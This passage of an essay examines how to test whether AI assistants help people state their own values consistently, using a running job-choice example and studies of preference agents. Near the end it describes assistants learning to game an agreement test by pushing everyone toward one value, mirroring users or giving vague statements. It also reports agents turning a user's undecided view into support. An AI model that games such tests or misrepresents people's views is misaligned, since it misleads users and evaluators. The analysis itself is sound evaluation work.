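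People did differ in stable ways. For example, some consistently rewarded long answers more than others did. But the typical participant had only six conversations, far too few to measure how that person differed. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated what the person rewarded from each half, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. When they simulated people with stable differences of the estimated size, the correlation was only 0.044 even for length, the clearest case. By the standard formula for how reliability grows with more data, an estimate with a reliability of 0.7 would take about 150 conversations per person, far more than the number of job offers Dana will have.

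The reasons people gave for their choices were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between the two halves. So people can explain their choices consistently even when the tester can barely tell what drives them. This is another reason not to treat three matching cards as a prediction of what Dana will do.

The result also depends on how the tester measures a value. People who said they cared about factual answers didn't give higher ratings to responses with more numbers and names in them, but they did give relatively higher ratings to models that other participants considered factual. If Dana's card is about "the life we have here" and the tester checks whether she picks jobs with a shorter commute, a failed prediction may mean that commute length is a poor measure of that value rather than that the card is wrong.

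Concrete statements predicted what people later rewarded better than abstract ones did. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones, but people's relative priorities among the seven qualities did not detectably predict how much they rewarded length. A card that reads "Dana would take the job if her partner were happy to move" is therefore easier to test than one that reads "Relationships matter to Dana."

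The tester can make the check more sensitive by designing the later cases around these statements, so that people with different cards should choose differently. The tester can then shuffle the cards again and check whether Dana's own card predicts her choices better than a stranger's does. A card that predicts well only because most people would choose the same way fails this comparison. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test by randomly reassigning people's stated priorities to other participants 1,000 times. With features measured from the text, the correct pairings did not do reliably better than the random ones.

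With a dozen cases from one person, her own card would have to predict her choices much better than a stranger's before a tester could distinguish the difference from luck. Suppose she has a 70 percent chance of choosing as her own card predicts and a 50 percent chance of choosing as the stranger's does. On average, her card would get about eight of the twelve cases right and the stranger's would get six, but the stranger's would still get eight or more right about one time in five. With several hundred people, the tester could easily detect the same difference and say whether the assistants generally produce cards that fit their owners, though not whether Dana's card fits her.

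## If helpers lead to different values, what should an AI learn from the person?

Suppose Dana puts her career first after talking to assistant A and her partner first after talking to assistant B. Another system has both statements and will pick the job openings she sees for the next few years. What it should learn from the statements depends on why they differ.

### Four causes of disagreement

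There are four likely explanations:

- Suggestion. Dana adopted whatever each assistant emphasized.
- Fuller help. B raised something relevant that A left out, such as the contract's clause about competitors.
- An unsettled value. Dana hasn't worked out how to weigh her career against her partner, so her answer depends on what she happens to be thinking about.
- Noise. Dana has a view, but she was tired or misread a question in one of the conversations.

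Two conversations can't separate these, since any of the four could produce one answer of each kind. A longer series does better. Here is what Dana might say if she talked to A twice, then to B twice, then to A again:

| Cause | A | A | B | B | A | What she says when asked why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | career | career | partner | partner | career | She can't name anything new that changed her mind |
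| Fuller help from B | career | career | partner | partner | partner | She names the clause |
| Unsettled value | career | partner | partner | career | partner | She gives different reasons each time and isn't sure |
| Noise | career | career | partner | career | career | She is surprised by the odd answer and takes it back |

The conversation in which Dana returns to A is the most informative. If she goes back to her old answer, she was probably following the helper. If she keeps the answer she gave with B, she may have learned something, but the effect of B's suggestion may also have lasted, as the effects of slanted chatbots did for two weeks in the experiments. The tester can give a printed list of the facts B raised to other people who have talked only to A. If their answers change in the same way, Dana's change more likely came from B's information than from B's suggestion.

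The order of the assistants also matters. If Dana had started with B, she would have known about the clause from the beginning and put her partner first all five times. Her record would then show no disagreement, so half the participants should start with each assistant.

Dana will give the same helper inconsistent answers if her value is unsettled or if her answers are noisy. Noisy answers vary around a view she holds, so more conversations reveal that view, but if her value is unsettled, she would keep going back and forth.

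Five answers aren't enough to diagnose Dana, though. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would exactly match the pattern for suggestion or for fuller help, in one direction or the other, one time in eight (4 of the 32 possible sequences). With several hundred people, a tester could estimate how common each pattern is. The causes can also combine, since a person with an unsettled value is probably the easiest to influence.

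### Keep only what holds with every helper

Economists usually judge what makes people better off by what they choose, but this doesn't work when a person's choice depends on how they are asked. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose keeping only the choices that don't conflict with each other. A person unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, if they never choose y when x is available, whatever the "ancillary conditions." These are features of the situation, such as which option is the default, that may affect a choice but don't affect how good the result is.

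Bernheim and Rangel suggest testing whether a feature is ancillary by imagining that someone else chooses for the person. A red car is still red if somebody else picks it for you, so its color is a feature of the car. The assistant Dana talked to beforehand is part of how she chose and makes no difference to what the job would be like, so the helper is an ancillary condition.

Suppose Dana also considers taking the job and living apart from her partner during the week. Her orders of preference are:

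- After A: move together, stay, live apart
- After B: stay, move together, live apart

She never chooses living apart when she could have either of the other options, so both are unambiguously better for her. Moving together and staying can't be compared, because she has chosen each over the other. The system could therefore hide openings that would force the couple apart, but would have to keep showing her jobs both near home and elsewhere.

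Dana's choices are consistent with each helper, so the rule here amounts to treating the Dana who talked to A and the Dana who talked to B as two people and accepting only the preferences they share. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never produces a cycle of preferences, unlike the majority vote over Dana's three rankings, and that any other rule that never overrules a choice leaves more options uncompared.

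Under their definitions, what someone is choosing between depends partly on the information they have, so some apparent conflicts disappear. If B told Dana about the clause and A didn't, she was choosing between different things in the two conversations. The tester should then compare only choices she made knowing the same facts. It is less clear what to do if B just reminded her of something she already knew.

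The gaps tend to grow as helpers are added, because another conversation can remove a comparison but never add one. If Dana really prefers staying and each conversation leads her to say so with probability 0.8, all ten conversations give that answer only 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). The tester therefore has to allow for the noise floor first. A persuasive enough helper could also talk her into living apart in one conversation, which would remove even that comparison.

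Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to leave out choices that people made in confusing or manipulative situations. But to leave out A on these grounds, the tester must already know that A manipulated Dana, which is what the test was meant to determine. They also concede that choices alone can't settle a related question, whether to trust what people choose in advance or what they choose in the moment.

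Their example about jam shows why it can be right to leave a gap. Someone chooses strawberry jam over any one other flavor, but takes nothing when offered thirty. Perhaps they don't want jam, or perhaps thirty flavors were too many to deal with. If Dana ignored a list of thirty openings, the system shouldn't conclude that she wants to stay where she is.

I worry most that this rule discards what only a good helper can bring out. Suppose four assistants ask Dana whether her job or her partner matters more, and each time she says her partner and chooses to stay. A fifth asks whether she has ever told him how much she wants to move. She realizes that she hasn't, and that she would choose to move if they could talk it through. The fifth conversation was the only one that helped Dana understand what she wants, but under this rule its only effect is to leave the system with no preference between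 moving and staying.

### Learn from people who withstand the helper

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out that Bernheim and Rangel's approach reveals nothing about people who choose inconsistently, who are the people whose choices depend on the situation. It also requires researchers to see the same person choose in several situations, which is rarely possible. With their own method, researchers need only one choice per person, and they learn about everyone else from the people who resist a push.

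Suppose a tester randomly assigns people like Dana to a helper that leans towards career or one that leans towards the partner. 70 percent of people with the career-leaning helper rank career first, compared with 45 percent of those with the partner-leaning one. If neither helper pushes anyone away from the answer it favours, anyone who resists one helper would give the same answer with the other. So the 45 percent who rank career first despite the partner-leaning helper are settled on career, and the 30 percent who rank their partner first despite the career-leaning helper are settled on their partner.

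| Group | With the career-leaning helper | With the partner-leaning helper | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled on career | career | career | 45% |
| Settled on partner | partner | partner | 30% |
| Follow the helper | career | partner | 25% |
| Move against the helper | partner | career | 0%, by assumption |

That makes 75 percent of people consistent, and 45/75, or 60 percent, of them rank career first. We don't know what the other 25 percent really care about most. The share of the whole population that puts career first could be anywhere from 45 percent, if they all care most about their partner, to 70 percent, if they all care most about their career.

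The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- What people really care about doesn't depend on which helper they get.
- Chance decides who gets which helper.
- People who would give the same answer with both helpers are right about what they care about.
- Nobody moves against a helper's lean.

A tester can guarantee only the random assignment. The assumption about consistent people fails if both helpers push people in the same direction, because people might then give the same wrong answer twice. The assumption about movement fails if some people dislike being pushed, as many participants did in the study of defense spending.

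If 5 percent of people move against the helper, only 40 percent are settled on career and 25 percent on their partner, and the range for the population widens to 40 to 75 percent. If any number of people can move against the helper, the range is 15 to 100 percent. The 60 percent estimate for consistent people then becomes a minimum, because people who move against the helper look settled on career in one group and on their partner in the other, which pulls the estimate towards 50 percent.

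Goldin and Reck apply the method to a company that changed how employees joined its pension plan. Participation was 49.1 percent when new employees had to sign up and 85.9 percent when the company enrolled them unless they opted out. So 63.2 percent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 percent of those wanted to be in the plan.

The inconsistent employees seem to have differed from the consistent ones. When employees were grouped by age, sex, race and pay, the consistent employees were generally more likely to want the plan in groups where more employees were consistent. Estimates of the share of inconsistent employees who wanted it ranged from 56 percent, assuming people follow the default when they have little at stake, to 71 percent, assuming they resemble consistent employees in the same group. A system that applied the 60 percent figure to people who follow their helper could make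 a similar mistake about Dana.

A tester can learn about people who follow the helper by making some of them harder to influence. Suppose the tester gives a random half of the participants an extra week before they answer. With the extra week, 60 percent rank career first after the career-leaning helper and 50 percent after the partner-leaning one. The gap has shrunk from 25 points to 10, so 15 percent of people have stopped following the helper. Career gained 5 points with the partner-leaning helper, so a third of that 15 percent put career first. This works only if the week helps people resist the helper's influence without changing what they care about, which would be doubtful if they spent it arguing with their partners.

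The method can't always classify Dana herself. If she ranks career first with the partner-leaning helper, the assumptions imply that she is settled. If she ranks it first with the career-leaning helper, she could belong to the 45 percent who are settled or the 25 percent who follow, so the chance that she is settled is 45/70, or about 64 percent. To find out, the tester needs her answer with the other helper. But Goldin and Reck note that the order in which people face the two situations can affect their choices, and Dana might look settled just because she remembers her first answer.

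Goldin and Reck mention a view, which they associate with Fischhoff, that inconsistent people have no preference worth counting on the question. Someone who holds it can stop at the 60 percent. I think this view too quickly dismisses values that people form with help. Employees probably didn't take the pension default as advice, since those who weren't automatically enrolled didn't move their contributions to the default rate. But an assistant's questions are supposed to help, and a person who changes their mind after a good one may have thought harder than someone who never does. Learning only from people whose answers stay the same with both helpers favors stubborn people and familiar slogans.

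### Keep both answers and act cautiously

The system could also store every answer with a probability and treat none as certain. Suppose two of Dana's four conversations ended with career first and two with partner first, and the system gives each answer a probability of one half. It can then estimate what Dana would want under each answer and how bad it would be to act on the wrong one, rather than averaging the two.

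Showing her an opening she doesn't want wastes a few seconds. Hiding one she would have wanted might be, say, 50 times as bad. If q is the probability that she would want the job, hiding it is better only when

50q < 1 − q

so q has to be below 1/51, or about 2 percent. Even if nine out of ten conversations had ended with her partner first, the system should keep showing her distant jobs. Before doing something she can't reverse, such as declining an offer for her, it should ask.

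In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) recommend something similar, which they call "empowerment under uncertainty." The less sure a system is about what someone wants, the more it should protect that person's ability to shape their own future. They add that preserving external options isn't enough, because a system can also narrow what a person can consider. Dana, for example, might see job listings from across the country but no longer think of herself as someone who would move.

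Caution causes problems when doing nothing also has consequences. Kanwal and Tran discuss a strict rule by Carroll and colleagues that allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always meets this standard, so a system that followed the rule would often do nothing. For Dana, doing nothing means the offer expires and she stays, which is the same result as following one of her two answers.

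The probabilities also depend on which helpers the tester included. If three of four assistants shared a leaning, that leaning would get a probability of 75 percent. If only one of the four explained the clause, the answer Dana gave with full information would get 25 percent, when it should probably replace the others. A probability also suggests that Dana already has an answer to discover, but if she is unsettled, she may not have one until she decides.

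### Let Dana choose without knowing the source

Dana is the obvious person to resolve the disagreement. The tester could show her the statements from A and B, along with the one she wrote alone, in random order and without saying where each came from. She could pick one, correct one, reject them all or say that she hasn't decided.

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) gives some reason for caution about people's approval of such statements. Twelve people in the UK helped build AI agents to represent them in decisions about household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from a survey, and the person corrected it in an interview of about an hour. The person and the agent then answered the same three questions. If their answers differed a lot, the system revised the description using what the person had said, and the agent answered again.

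Ten of the twelve people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when people and agents separately answered questions about new scenarios, their answers matched in some cases but not in others. Agents never chose a neutral answer, although people sometimes did. Agents also expressed strong support or opposition more often than people did, and their answers were more alike. On a proposal to slow electric car charging when renewable power is scarce, whenever a person and their agent clearly disagreed, the agent was in favor and the person was against.

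Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own, and a few changed their minds. The agent's answer seems to have clarified the view of one man who had opposed automated control of his appliances. He realized from it that he disliked control by somebody else, and would be happy to automate the appliances himself.

Another participant wanted cheaper energy for poor households to be available only at certain times, partly to discourage people from watching TV all day. The agent's answer stressed how hard it would be for these households to change when they use energy. The participant said it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want." The participant's approval looks more like the result of suggestion, or like a preference for the kinder answer after seeing it.

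Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine." People saw few tests, most of which ended well, and they may have accepted general statements as personal ones, a tendency known as the Barnum effect. They may also have been fond of something they had helped make, or have wanted to look considerate. The study can't separate these plausible explanations. It had twelve participants and one model, and people's views on such unfamiliar topics may have changed between the interview and the survey.

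Hiding the sources would keep Dana from favoring a statement because it came from an assistant she trusts or helped to set up. But she could still pick the best-written or most flattering statement, just as some people preferred a model's value chart to their own.

A tester can reduce this by having someone else rewrite all the statements at the same length and in the same style. The tester can also add a stranger's statement and a vague one that would suit nearly anyone. If people often choose these, their approval means little. "I haven't decided" has to be an option too, because one of Fell's participants described her view on a proposal as a "50/50 grey area" and the agent turned it into a yes. The tester should also ask Dana what she would do in a case where the statements lead to different choices, so that she has to think about what each one means.

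However, the person who rewrites the statements is another helper, and Dana can only choose from what earlier helpers produced. She may also reject a good statement because she hasn't had the conversation that would explain it. For example, "I want to be free to leave a job" might seem irrelevant to someone who doesn't know about the clause. Each statement should therefore come with the facts behind it, but somebody has to select those facts, and they can also persuade her.

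### Accept the influence and set limits on it

The rules so far try to undo or bypass the helper's influence. Kanwal and Tran think this is hopeless in general, because people construct their preferences by interacting with the world and AI systems are now part of it. They propose to govern how preferences change. Their framework, presented at a workshop in January 2026, treats a person's preferences as something that develops over time, like their beliefs and circumstances. A system may still try to improve the person's well-being, but only within five constraints:

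- Inner coherence. The system shouldn't create much conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement. The person should be able to look back at the end and approve of what happened.
- Bounded influence. The system shouldn't move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Epistemic integrity. The person's factual beliefs shouldn't become less accurate on average.
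- Empowerment under uncertainty, the form of caution described above.

Bounded influence is closest to a helper-independence test. Write θₜ for the person's preferences at time t, π for the system's way of acting and π₀ for a baseline. The influence at time t is the distance between the expected preferences under each:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Designers set one limit for Δ at any time and another for its total. Suppose Dana's weight on career would have stayed at 0.2, but is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 after her first, second and third conversations with the assistant. Then Δ is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, for a total of 0.8. With limits of 0.35 at any time and 1.0 in total, the assistant breaks the first limit after the third conversation.

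The formula has two weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on Δ at each time to control how fast preferences change, but Δ measures how far preferences are from the baseline. An assistant would pass if it moved Dana by 0.3 in one evening but fail if it moved her by 0.4 over ten years. Δ also compares expected preferences, so opposite movements cancel out. If Dana's weight would have been 0.5 and the assistant is equally likely to take it to 0.1 or 0.9, Δ is zero. Measuring the distance for each possible path before averaging would prevent this cancellation.

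Someone also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, but they admit that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences involve addiction or violence. They also leave open how to measure the distance, how strict the limits should be and how to represent the layers of preference. People can therefore use the framework to state constraints, but not yet to certify an assistant.

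Even after these choices, a limit on the amount of influence treats good and bad influence alike. An honest explanation of the clause might influence Dana as much as an hour of flattery, and a strict limit would block both. The constraint on factual accuracy helps, because the explanation makes her beliefs more accurate. But an assistant can mislead her without saying anything false, for example by asking only what she would miss if she left.

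Reflective endorsement doesn't solve this either, because the assistant has already influenced Dana by the time she looks back. The more completely it persuaded her, the more likely she is to approve. Asking her again after she has talked to a different helper, or to none for a while, would make her approval more informative.

### Match the rule to the cause

No single rule suits every disagreement, so the system should first use whatever evidence it has about why the answers differ. If they differ by no more than the noise floor, it can use the most common one. If Dana changed her answer because of a fact that she can name and that also changes people's answers when they read it on paper, the system should keep her later answer, even though most of her helpers led to a different one. Requiring helpers to agree would do the most harm in this case.

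If her answers follow the helpers' leanings, the safest choice is to keep only the answers she gives with all of them. Goldin and Reck's method can show how common such people are. If she is unsettled, the system should record that, keep her options open and mention any deadlines after which she could no longer choose. Often the system won't know why her answers differ. It should then store her statements with the conversations that produced them and ask her again before doing anything hard to reverse.

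### Training helpers to agree

If developers start to reward assistants for passing a helper-independence test, the assistants may learn to agree without clarifying anything. In the earlier example with four possible values, two honest conversations lead Dana to the same answer about 65 percent of the time. Now suppose two other assistants push everyone to put their partner first and succeed 90 percent of the time, with the remaining answers spread evenly over the other three values. They agree

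0.9² + 3 × (0.1/3)² ≈ 0.81

or 81 percent of the time. Training that rewards agreement would favor the assistants that push.

Developers could also require that different people get different answers. That would prevent assistants from pushing everyone towards the same value, but assistants could meet both requirements by mirroring each person's opening message. Or they could learn to steer people towards statements so vague that blind coders count them as the same.

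No experiment seems to have trained assistants on such a test. The closest evidence is that Fell's agents gave similar answers even though their descriptions were of different people. For example, all of them at first supported cheaper energy for poor households, though not all the participants did. They stopped only when their descriptions said explicitly that the person preferred other kinds of support. Fell attributes the similarity to the models' training data and to later training that rewards balanced and decisive answers. If training for other purposes can make agents this similar, training them to agree would probably make them even more so.

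Developers should therefore not train the assistants on the opening messages, choice cases or coders' decisions that the tester will use, and the tester should replace these regularly. Some comparisons should involve a human interviewer or an assistant from a developer that has never trained on the test. The tester can also reverse the leaning in the opening message to expose mirroring. Finally, the tester can check whether people still learn anything new from the assistant, since assistants that never mention the clause might agree perfectly with each other.
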